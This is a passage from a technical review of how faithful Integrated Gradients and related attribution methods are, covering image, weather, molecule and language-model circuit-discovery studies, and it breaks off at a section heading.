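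They also compared the attributions with the input itself, to check whether the maps merely copied it. The spatial patterns had almost nothing in common, but fields with large values tended to get a larger share of the attribution. They compared the maps using an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation. Most inputs are far from the place in question, and their near-zero scores would have inflated a rank correlation, much as the black pixels did on MNIST.

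The researchers tested the convergence of the numerical approximation by doubling the number of steps. For the worst forecasts, attributions computed with four steps typically accounted for 96% of the change from the baseline output, and the maps and rankings changed little with more steps. Some forecasts still had gaps above 5%, and the researchers recommend eight steps if a graphics processor is available. The integral was therefore not unusually hard to approximate for the forecasts with the largest errors.

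One of the bad forecasts shows how a faithful ranking can disagree with expert knowledge. In August 2020, the model badly mispredicted rainfall at a point in Louisiana six hours after Hurricane Laura reached land. A meteorologist would expect moisture and wind to matter most, but IG gave them little or no weight and ranked temperature and air pressure patterns at higher altitudes first. When the researchers removed fields one at a time, the ones with a large share of the IG attribution were the ones that changed the forecast. The ranking would still be a poor explanation if judged by annotation agreement.

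The researchers suggest that the model, which uses a coarse global grid, may estimate rainfall from large-scale circulation instead of the processes that produce rain. A ranking that matched the textbook would not have revealed this possible cause of the error. The temperature forecast for the same place was accurate, and IG put most weight on the recent temperature nearby, as an expert would probably expect.

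These tests cover bad predictions by a model that was well trained overall, so they don't establish what happens in a badly trained network. They also don't cover near-ties between classes, because the model predicts numbers.

### Explaining right and wrong answers

Splitting a classifier's results by correctness also requires choosing which class to explain. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, notes that the results of deletion tests depend on whether they track the predicted class or the true one. The size of the deleted pieces also affects the results. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) proves that a model's unreliable probabilities on damaged inputs directly distort the measured predictive power of a group of features.

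Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) split their results this way in *Tracing the Evidence*, for a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. They used eight attribution methods to rank pieces of the picture and words of the question, then removed or restored them in that order. At each step they measured how likely the model still was to give its original response, right or wrong. The eight methods included AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, but not IG.

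AttnLRP did slightly better on wrong answers than on right ones in all three sets of questions. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, its insertion score was 0.565 for wrong answers and 0.501 for right ones. Its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.265 for wrong answers and 0.276 for right ones. When the researchers removed only pieces of the picture, insertion scores were still slightly higher for wrong answers, but deletion scores were worse, at 0.405 compared with 0.348 for right ones on MathVista.

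*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examined language models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. Explanations from separate attribution methods, none of which used gradients, were about equally faithful for correct and incorrect decisions. The models' own explanations were less consistent. Claude 4.6's were much less faithful when its decision was wrong, although adding worked examples to the prompt removed most of the difference.

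*PhaseWin* (2026) has the closest comparison to IG, because it tested a method called Gradient Integral that also adds up gradients along a path. For each of three ImageNet classifiers, it tested this and other attribution methods on 5,000 correctly classified photographs and 2,000 misclassified ones. It divided each photograph into 50 regions and inserted or deleted them in order of attribution.

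The network usually gives its wrong answers a lower probability, which lowers both the insertion and deletion scores, so the gap between the two is more informative than the raw scores. Deleting regions in one order produces the same series of pictures as inserting them in the reverse order, so a random order should score about the same on both tests. A positive gap therefore means that the ranking beats a random one. The last column divides the gap by the highest probability that the class reached during insertion, on average. All results are for the class the network predicted.

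| Network | Predictions | Insertion | Deletion | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Correct | 0.506 | 0.335 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-101 | Wrong | 0.293 | 0.162 | 0.23 |
| CLIP RN101 | Correct | 0.354 | 0.227 | 0.16 |
| CLIP RN101 | Wrong | 0.193 | 0.115 | 0.15 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Correct | 0.421 | 0.501 | −0.09 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Wrong | 0.247 | 0.298 | −0.07 |

Insertion scores fall by about 40% when the predictions are wrong, but the relative gap hardly changes, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the attributions are less faithful. The choice of network matters far more than whether its prediction is correct.

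The raw scores fall much further when the attributions explain the true class of the misclassified photographs. For ResNet-101, insertion falls to 0.092 and deletion to 0.049. The network gives the true class little probability, so these scores would be lower under any ranking. The relative gap is still 0.17, only a little below its value for correct predictions.

For CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer, the path method and the plain gradient both ranked regions worse than a random order would, even when the prediction was correct. A slow search that tried out different regions found a better ranking, with an insertion score of 0.824 and a deletion score of 0.139 on the correctly classified photographs.

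## Accurate models with misleading attributions

Nobody knows in detail how CLIP ViT-L/14 recognises a photograph, so it is hard to say why its attributions were poor. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building networks whose decision rules they knew in advance.

### Networks with hand-set weights

The researchers set the weights of 14 graph neural networks by hand. Each network takes in a molecule as a set of atoms connected by bonds, and detects one motif, a particular arrangement of atoms. They tested every network on molecules that contained its motif and on more than five million that didn't, and found no errors. In the main version, the output for a real molecule is always exactly 0 or 1. These networks are therefore about as accurate and confident as a classifier can be, and they can't have been poorly trained, because their weights weren't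 learned.

A faithful attribution should rank the motif's atoms above all others. The table gives the chance that a random atom in the motif outscored a random atom outside it, averaged over the motifs. One version of the networks caps the output at 1, and the other takes the maximum over all atoms, without a cap.

| Method | Capped output | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.999 | 0.971 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.989 | 0.987 |
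| Input times gradient | 0.500 | 0.971 |
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.972 |

When the output is capped, saturation leaves the plain gradient no better than chance. With the maximum, the gradient reaches only one copy of the motif, even if the molecule contains several.

IG with the capped output ranked the atoms perfectly in every tested molecule for 11 of the 14 motifs and failed only occasionally for two others. For the remaining motif, its ranking was imperfect in 173 of 1,137 molecules, or about 15%.

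This motif includes a nitrogen atom, and Matuszek and colleagues traced one failure to the way the network counts the carbons attached to it. The network needs a neuron that recognises a nitrogen with four carbon neighbours. Each carbon sends the nitrogen a message, which is the product of three numbers describing the sender, the receiver and the bond. In a real molecule all three are 1, so the neuron adds up four messages and subtracts 3. On the IG path from a baseline of zeros, all three numbers equal $\alpha$, and the neuron's output is

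$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3).$$

This stays at zero until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.91. Later layers have their own thresholds, so the gradient of the final output appears only at about 0.96 and peaks near 0.98. During this brief rise, strengthening any of the four carbons, including one outside the motif, raises the output. In the molecule examined, that carbon outranked two atoms of the motif.

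The network detects the motif whether that carbon is present or absent, because a separate circuit handles nitrogens with three carbon neighbours. But if the carbon is present at partial strength, the output can fall to 0. IG correctly measures a dependence that exists along its path, but no real molecule contains part of an atom. Numerical error may also have contributed, because the researchers used their software's default number of steps and such a short rise is hard to sample.

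Two networks can make the same predictions for all real molecules and still have different IG maps. For one small motif, the original network has a single layer, and IG ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules. Matuszek and colleagues then built a six-layer version. Four of its layers only copy earlier results forward, multiplying them by signals from neighbouring atoms that mean "this atom is bonded to something". In a real molecule these signals are always on, so they never change the prediction. On the scaled inputs along IG's path they are weaker, and the output depends on how strong each neighbour's signal is. IG therefore spread its scores over neighbours outside the motif and ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of the molecules. Implementation invariance doesn't apply, because the two networks compute different functions on the scaled inputs.

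These networks show that such failures can happen, but not how often they happen in trained networks. IG did much worse on a hand-built network that uses a more standard kind of layer and detects whether a molecule contains both fluorine and a carbon double-bonded to oxygen. It scored 0.708, without a perfect ranking in any of 9,999 molecules. This is partly because the network encodes oxygen as a list of zeros, which is identical to the baseline, so IG has to give oxygen a score of zero. The atom next to the fluorine matters only because it is there to receive a message, and its own features add nothing. Even though the network's rules are known, whether IG is wrong to ignore that atom depends on whether the user is asking about its features or its existence.

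### Removing pixels and retraining

There is no list of the correct pixels for an ordinary image classifier, and a deletion test can mislead because the network was not trained on images with pixels removed. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) addresses the deletion problem by training a new network on the altered images, a test called remove-and-retrain (ROAR).

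One study used each attribution method to rank the pixels of every picture, removed a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test pictures, and trained a new network from scratch. If the new network's accuracy fell sharply, the removed pixels must have held information that the rest of the picture couldn't replace. The study trained five networks for each method and each share of removed pixels. Many popular methods did no better than removing pixels at random. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which both combine many noisy attribution maps, beat random removal.

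*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with eight methods, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels. IG did poorly at finding the most important pixels, despite the axioms it satisfies, while Grad-CAM and the paper's own pruning methods did best.

ROAR has an important weakness as a test of faithfulness, because the retrained network may not use the same features as the original. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* describes a network that relies only on $x_1$ when $x_2$ would serve equally well. A correct attribution ranks $x_1$ first. But when ROAR removes $x_1$ and retrains, the new network learns to use $x_2$ and is just as accurate, so the correct attribution fails the test. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, which introduced ROAR, notes that accuracy may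 not fall until every redundant feature is removed.

The shape of the removed region can also reveal the label. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, a new network can learn to recognise the bird-shaped gap, and the method scores badly because it was precise. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR scores, which might partly explain the success of Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse.

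### Gradients that leak

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, changed the test to compare the two ends of a ranking. They trained one new network on pictures that kept only the top $k$% of pixels, and another on pictures that kept only the bottom $k$%:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%).$$

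A random ranking should score zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful to a new network than those with the smallest.

Pixels were ranked by the size of the logit's gradient, and each result was averaged over five runs. The score was positive for a small network trained on photographs of house numbers and close to zero for one trained on Fashion MNIST. For residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ten groups of ImageNet classes, it was negative whenever the images kept less than about 40% of their pixels.

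Adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures with small disturbances chosen to mislead it, made the score positive on all four datasets. The score rose with the size of the disturbances. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the pixels kept, standard versions of three further network designs scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, and adversarially trained versions scored about 15. The adversarially trained networks were less accurate on ordinary pictures, so here, as in the tests by Srinivas and Fleuret, the less accurate networks had the more informative gradients.

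DiffROAR shares ROAR's assumption that the new networks learn the same features as the old one. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the label information was. Each image stacks two blocks in random order. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other holds a square pattern that is the same for both classes. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and their predictions almost never changed when the researchers blanked out the pattern.

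The gradients nevertheless highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, they highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues use the term "feature leakage" for cases where the gradient for one picture also marks the places where other pictures have their digit. The leakage also occurred with IG and four other methods, but not in adversarially trained networks.

A simplified version of the task makes the cause visible. Suppose an input has ten numbers, all zero except for one of the first five, which is 1 or −1 and gives the label. The function

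$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

classifies every input correctly. Its gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers, wherever the signal is. Shah and colleagues prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer can end up with the same kind of gradient, equally large in every position that could hold the signal and zero elsewhere. In this noiseless example, IG with a baseline of zeros solves the problem, because it multiplies by the input and so gives the four empty positions nothing. It can't do this for BlockMNIST, where the uninformative block contains a visible pattern.

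These gradients accurately describe the effect of small changes, since drawing part of a digit over the pattern could alter the output. But they mislead a user who wants to know which part of the picture the network used. Shah and colleagues accept that the effect looks natural in hindsight, but point out that people would easily misread it. They also checked whether the gradients were noise left over from the starting weights. After training, gradients were at least ten times larger than before and uncorrelated with their earlier values, so the leak came from what the networks had learned.

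### Planted features

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* applied the idea behind its X-ray timestamp example to photographs of two similar bird species. The researchers reassigned the labels by coin toss and altered every picture in one class, for example with a watermark, a blur or a change of hue. Because the labels were random, the 70 of 100 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy must have relied almost entirely on the alteration.

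For these networks, nearly all of the attribution should fall in the region that the alteration could affect. The researchers measured that region's share of the total absolute attribution for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, but didn't test IG. None of the five methods consistently placed close to 100% there. SHAP did best, averaging 69% in regions that covered 40% of the picture. For most methods and alterations, the share barely rose during training, even though the networks' growing accuracy meant that they were relying increasingly on the alteration.

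A map can be useful even when the watermark's share is low, because small scores elsewhere add up over a large area. If a watermark covers 5% of a picture and its pixels score ten times as high as the rest, its share of the total is only about 34%, but anyone looking at the map would notice it.

The result also depends on which region is counted. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a network can recognise the second class by the empty space at the top, and a faithful map may then highlight that space. The paper therefore counts every place where an alteration could appear, and criticises earlier tests that counted only the alteration present in the image being explained.

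It also disputes the background test by Adebayo and colleagues, in which IG seemed to do well. Networks trained on that dataset could reach high accuracy from either the backgrounds or the animals alone, an ambiguity that reassigning the labels removes. The correct map therefore didn't have to put all its weight on the background, and IG's similarity to a map that does is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it first appears.

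### Bright watermarks

Developers often take a highlighted watermark as proof that a network has learned a shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this inference with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, some with a translucent watermark. They trained 25 networks on each of three training sets. The watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first set, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third.

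The first group did learn the shortcut. These networks ranked a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat with probability 0.92 on pictures with the same bias, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. For networks trained on the balanced set, the probability was 0.89 in both cases.

Clark and colleagues then compared the average absolute attribution score in the watermark's area with the average over the whole picture. For all five attribution methods, including IG, this ratio was around 2 if the test picture had a watermark and around 1 if it didn't, regardless of how the network was trained. For IG, the presence of a watermark explained 64% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the training watermarks were biased or balanced explained only 2%. The ratio was highest for the networks trained without watermarks.

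They also repeated the experiment with inverted colour codes, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate. But for networks trained with watermarks, IG now gave the watermark area a smaller share of the attribution when the watermark was present than when it was absent. This reversal would be expected with a baseline of zeros, the usual default, because inverting the codes changes that baseline from a black picture to a white one.

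A second study changed the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. IG again gave lightness a larger share of the attribution in brighter photographs, whether or not lightness had predicted the label during training.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect visual salience and depend little on the model. Their results more firmly support the narrower conclusion that the strength of an unsigned highlight is poor evidence of a shortcut. A network trained on balanced watermarks may have to process the watermark to recognize the animal behind it. Watermarks may also disrupt the predictions of a network that never saw them in training, and the networks in that group did score lower on watermarked pictures. A faithful map could highlight the watermark in both cases. Taking absolute values also discards information that might have separated the groups, since only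 the biased networks were trained in a way that would lead them to use the watermark consistently as evidence for "dog".

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that IG can mislead for a more general reason. The theorem covers every complete and linear attribution method, including IG and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it.

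The theorem concerns a user who wants to know what happens to the output when a feature moves a limited distance from its current value. It makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take any value in an interval around its current one, and the baseline isn't confined to that interval.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave as specified near the input and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition.

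Under these assumptions, for any two ways a model might behave near the input, there are two models that behave in those ways and have the same score for the feature. Three one-feature models with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2 illustrate this.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | IG score | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(0,\, x-1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(x,\, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
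| $\min(2x,\, 3-x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If $x$ is a loan applicant's savings and the output is a credit score, saving a little more would raise the score under the first model, leave it unchanged under the second and lower it under the third. IG gives savings an attribution of 1 under all three. Models that respond identically to a small change in savings can also get different attributions. For example, $6\min(x, 1)$ is flat at $x = 2$, like the second model, but its IG attribution is 6.

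The phrase "no better than random guessing" has a precise meaning in this work. Suppose the user must decide between behaviours A and B from the attribution alone. Let $p_A$ be the user's lowest chance of being right over all models with behaviour A, and $p_B$ the lowest chance over all models with behaviour B. The theorem gives

$$p_A + p_B \le 1.$$

A coin toss reaches the same limit, with 0.5 for each. The result is therefore about the worst case. It doesn't mean that the scores are random, or that they mislead for most networks people train.

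Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem also occurs outside the worst case. They prove that, in a family of simple polynomials with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope for at least a quarter of the models. They also tested ten trained networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved each feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output was higher on one side than the other, and whether it varied an unusual amount. They then tried to predict both results from the attributions.

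IG and SHAP scored close to chance in almost all of these tests, although the networks for several datasets were at least 99% accurate. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method scored close to chance on images. The researchers approximated IG with only 20 steps, so some of its errors may be numerical.

The theorem does not rule out several uses of attributions. IG still correctly accounts for the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, which is what it was designed to do. All three models in the table do rise by 1 between 0 and 2. If the model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behaviour. The plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, and it distinguishes all three models in the table. A user who knows more about the network may also be able to rule out the misleading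 alternatives, although a limit on how steeply the output can change isn't enough by itself.

A user can also skip attribution and query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels that might hold a watermark, and a model whose output can change only at a limited rate. About 20,000 evaluations would find at least 90% of the cases where a 5% change in the pixels alters the output by more than 1%, without false alarms. This takes far more computation than one IG map, but it tests whether changing those pixels changes the output.

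### Are attributions useful in practice?

Stephen Casper and colleagues raised a different objection in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They wrote that interpretability tools had rarely uncovered unknown faults, partly because the tools depend on a dataset. An attribution map explains the network's output for an input the user already has. If a network fails only when a picture contains some unusual object, and the user has no such picture, even a perfect map can't reveal the fault.

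They also ran an easier test, in which they planted trojans (hidden triggers that make a model give a wrong answer) in an image classifier. Given pictures that contained the triggers, the 16 attribution methods they tested still often failed to identify the triggers. Similarly, in the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants who saw IG maps didn't give a lower rating to the classifier that relied on backgrounds.

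One reply is that users often already have the input, because they want to explain a known case such as a rejected application or a badly wrong forecast. The rainfall forecast after Hurricane Laura was one such case.

In that case, the researchers used IG to form a suspicion that they could then check with a direct test. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* also recommends that, before examining the real network, developers train one that is certain to use a known artefact and see whether their chosen method highlights it. Clark and colleagues' results suggest adding a network that has no reason to use the artefact, because a method that highlights the artefact in both networks can't show which one has learned to rely on it.

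## Integrated Gradients inside language models

Researchers can test a language model's components directly with activation patching. They run the model on one prompt, replace one component's activation with its value from another prompt, and measure how much the output changes. This gives them a standard for judging gradient attributions.

Patching is also slow because it takes a separate run for each edge, a connection that carries one component's output into another. The components are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLPs, which process each word separately. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges, so researchers use gradients to estimate all the effects at once. They keep the highest-scoring edges as a circuit, a small part of the network that should reproduce the model's behaviour on a task.

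### Scoring an edge

Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an edge's activation between two prompts by the gradient on one of them. Like input times gradient, it gives an important edge a score of zero wherever the output is flat. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) replaced the single gradient with the average gradient along a path and called the result EAP-IG.

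One of their tasks is indirect object identification (IOI). A clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave some milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The altered prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", making "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The target $M$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which avoids the problems of explaining a single logit.

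The altered prompt serves as the baseline. Software can't blend two words as text, so it blends their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$(z_u - z'_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial M\big(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s-s')\big)}{\partial z_v}.$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the embeddings of the clean and altered prompts, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on those prompts, and $z_v$ is the input to $v$. The score estimates how far the target would fall if the edge carried its altered activation.

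Hanna and colleagues averaged the scores over many prompts and built the circuit backwards from the output, each time adding the connected edge with the largest absolute score. They then ran the clean prompts with altered activations on every edge outside the circuit. Circuit faithfulness is the share of the difference between the target's clean and altered values that remains in this run. In GPT-2 small, the average IOI target was 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on altered ones, so a circuit that reached 2.30 would have a faithfulness of 0.60.

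### Comparison with real patching

On IOI, EAP-IG circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG did much better than plain EAP on subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP's circuits recovered nothing until they had 1,000 edges, because they lacked a crucial edge from the embeddings to the first MLP.

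On each of six tasks, EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with the effects of patching. But EAP's ranking of the full set of edges was closer to patching's, and EAP-IG's was generally closer only among the top 50 or so. EAP-IG needed only five steps, far fewer than IG usually needs. Averaging the gradients at the two ends of the path worked about as well on every task except subject-verb agreement.

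EAP-IG can rank edges incorrectly even when the integral is computed exactly. IG's path changes each input feature at a constant rate, but a hidden activation may change slowly at first and quickly later. Suppose an input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, two components compute $y_1 = x$ and $y_2 = x^2$, and the target is $0.8y_1 + y_2^2$. Patching $y_1$ lowers the target by 0.8, and patching $y_2$ lowers it by 1. EAP-IG scores them 0.8 and 0.67, respectively, which reverses their order.

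Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, correct this with CEAP, a method that multiplies each gradient by the distance the activation moves during that step. CEAP gives 0.8 and 1 in the example. They prove that it always orders components correctly when the components' effects add together, but the proof doesn't cover components that interact.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the error of the single-gradient method directly. If patching changes an activation by $\delta$ and the gradient predicts an effect $\hat\Delta$, the largest part of the error is usually $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ describes how the gradient itself changes. They flag a component as unreliable when

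$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}$$

is large. For $y_2^2$, with $y_2$ patched from 1 to 0, the gradient predicts a drop of 2 instead of 1 and $\tilde R$ is 0.5, which is exactly the relative error. Adding the error term to the estimate corrects it.

On a completely flat stretch, both the gradient and its rate of change are zero, so this correction adds nothing. A version that splits the patch into several steps can detect changes further along. In the hardest setting that Zhang and Wang tested, it was more accurate than IG while using less than a third of the computation. With equal computation, it was only 1.2 percentage points more accurate.

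### When the model barely prefers an answer

Circuit faithfulness is calculated by dividing by the change in the target between the altered and clean prompts, so, like the completeness gap, it can become very large when that change is small. If the change a circuit produces differs from the full model's by 0.04, the relative error is 0.05 when the model's target changes by 0.80, but 2 when it changes by 0.02.

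Wu and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, even when they built a separate circuit for each prompt. Most circuits of about 826 edges had a small relative error, but one had a relative error of 20. For the same prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had a relative error of 0.267, and some larger circuits had relative errors of around 80. The extreme values usually came from prompts where the target hardly changed, and the absolute error tended to be smaller on those prompts. Wu and colleagues therefore consider most of this variation harmless. It still matters when explaining a near-tie, because a small absolute error can change which answer the circuit scores higher.

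A near-tie on the clean prompt makes the divisor small only if the altered prompt is also close to a tie, as it is in IOI. In a test of gender bias, the altered prompts favoured the opposite pronoun, with an average target of −3.22, so a clean prompt with a target of zero would still leave a change of about 3.

Researchers differ in how they treat prompts where the model is unsure or wrong. Hanna and colleagues avoided tasks that were too hard for GPT-2 small. In a task about naming categories, they also dropped prompts where the probability of the right answers exceeded that of the wrong ones by less than 0.1. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has one track for finding circuits and another for locating concepts. The concept track excludes every example that the model gets wrong. In the circuit track, the models were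 at least 71% accurate on every task with published results. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, kept the rare prompts where the model leaned towards the wrong answer. Published circuits therefore mostly describe how models succeed, and provide little evidence about whether EAP-IG can explain the models' mistakes.

### Different prompts, different circuits

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary. They computed the exact effects of patching edges in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching (EAP), a gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Some of the variation therefore comes from the model, and the gradient approximation adds more.

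Méloux and colleagues then looked for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using IOI, subject-verb agreement and a task about completing a range of years. They repeated the search on 100 resampled datasets and compared the circuits' edges with the Jaccard index. The index averaged 0.56 with resampled datasets, 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. The Llama models' circuits varied more than GPT-2 small's. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index exceeds 0.8 under resampling, which is higher than the average they found.

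Changing the settings could reduce the overlap between circuits further. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, changing both how EAP-IG combined scores across prompts and which replacement activations it used gave an index of only 0.086 on the year task. On IOI, EAP-IG and the version that averages only the two endpoint gradients had an index of 0.071. Both comparisons involved tiny circuits, with three shared edges between circuits of 10 and 28 edges in the first and one shared edge between circuits of 6 and 9 in the second. The IOI circuits also disagreed with the full model on about 70% of prompts or more, so they were poor explanations regardless of how much they overlapped.

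The choice of altered prompt also affects the circuit, just as the choice of baseline affects attributions to input features. When Méloux and colleagues replaced the altered prompt with random noise added to the embeddings, the circuit depended on the strength of the noise.

Wu and colleagues tested whether CEAP reduces the variation. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and searched for circuits in four models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful.

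A better formula can't remove differences that exist in the model. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of subject-verb agreement templates whose circuits shared almost no edges. The paraphrasing result from Méloux and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because they didn't paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts. Averaging over both groups could produce a circuit that describes neither, much as averaging over networks can mix incompatible explanations. In one case, patching a circuit from one sentence was meant to encourage plural verbs in another, but it encouraged singular verbs instead.

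### Results on the benchmark

The benchmark's circuit track tests circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of a model's edges. Circuit-model distance is the average gap between these circuits' faithfulness and 1, so lower is better. Randomly chosen circuits have a distance of about 0.7. The table compares EAP with two versions of EAP-IG, one that blends the prompts' embeddings and one that blends hidden activations layer by layer. Accuracy is how often the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

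| Model and task | Accuracy | EAP | EAP-IG, embeddings | EAP-IG, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, IOI | 100% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2 2B, questions about colours | 100% | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2 2B, easy science questions | 79% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, IOI | 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, questions about colours | 92% | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
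| Llama-3.1 8B, easy science questions | 93% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions | 79% | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended embeddings performs best on average. Its clearest gain over EAP was on IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where the distance fell from 0.15 to 0.02. But plain EAP did as well or better for Llama on multiple-choice questions. Llama's circuits were worst on the task where the model was least accurate, though this pattern did not hold for Gemma.

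The distance also depends little on how well small circuits perform, because circuits with more than 20% of the edges account for four fifths of the average. Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with only 1–2% of the edges, but a method whose circuits recovered nothing with 2% of the edges and everything with 5% would still score about 0.035.

The benchmark also includes a model trained to implement a known IOI circuit. The chance that an edge in this circuit outranked one outside it was 0.71 for EAP-IG with embeddings, 0.81 for EAP-IG with activations and 0.73 for EAP. Patching itself scored 0.28, below the random control. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran patching on too few examples, and that testing edges one at a time can misjudge their combined effect. Patching is therefore an imperfect standard for judging an edge's role in a circuit.

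*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable changes to the testing method often alter faithfulness scores significantly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reported that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions worked particularly well in a later competition on the benchmark.

### The case for a straight path

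Apollo Research's blog post *Interpretability* defends IG as a way to measure how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in the next. It argues for the straight path on the grounds that the axes used to describe a hidden layer's activation vector are often arbitrary.

Suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the activation is (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that one points along the diagonal, the activation has no component along the other axis, so that axis should get no attribution. The straight path stays on the diagonal, so it assigns none. A path that raises the first number before the second leaves the diagonal and can assign attribution to the other axis. The post sketches a proof that only the straight path always avoids this while also satisfying completeness and three other standard axioms.

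This argument supports blending hidden activations. When EAP-IG blends embeddings instead, the hidden activations usually follow a curve. The benchmark results, however, don't show that using a straight path produces more faithful circuits.

Apollo Research had no principled way to choose the baseline. A baseline of zero is arbitrary, and the average activation is inconsistent between layers, because feeding one layer's average into the next doesn't generally produce the next layer's average. To combine scores across a dataset, the researchers square them, average them and take the square root. An edge that scores 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest gets a combined score of 1, whereas EAP-IG's plain average would give it 0. The combined scores no longer satisfy completeness.

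One commenter rejected completeness as a requirement and doubted that any sensible method could satisfy it. Someone replied that scores hardly count as attributions without a constraint like it. When components are redundant, scores can add up to the correct total without predicting the effect of removing one component. For example, if the target is $\min(a+b, 1)$ and both components equal 1, removing either changes nothing, yet IG with a baseline of zero gives each 0.5.

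The same commenter saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline. This objection is strongest when the baseline is zeros or averages, which the model may never produce. EAP-IG uses a real prompt as its baseline, although the points between it and the input prompt are not real prompts.

Removing a component is faster than IG for a single pair of features, which led another commenter to ask why anyone would use IG. For all pairs between two layers of $d$ features, however, removal takes about $d^2$ runs, while IG takes about $d$ times the number of steps.

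### Interventions the model was trained to handle

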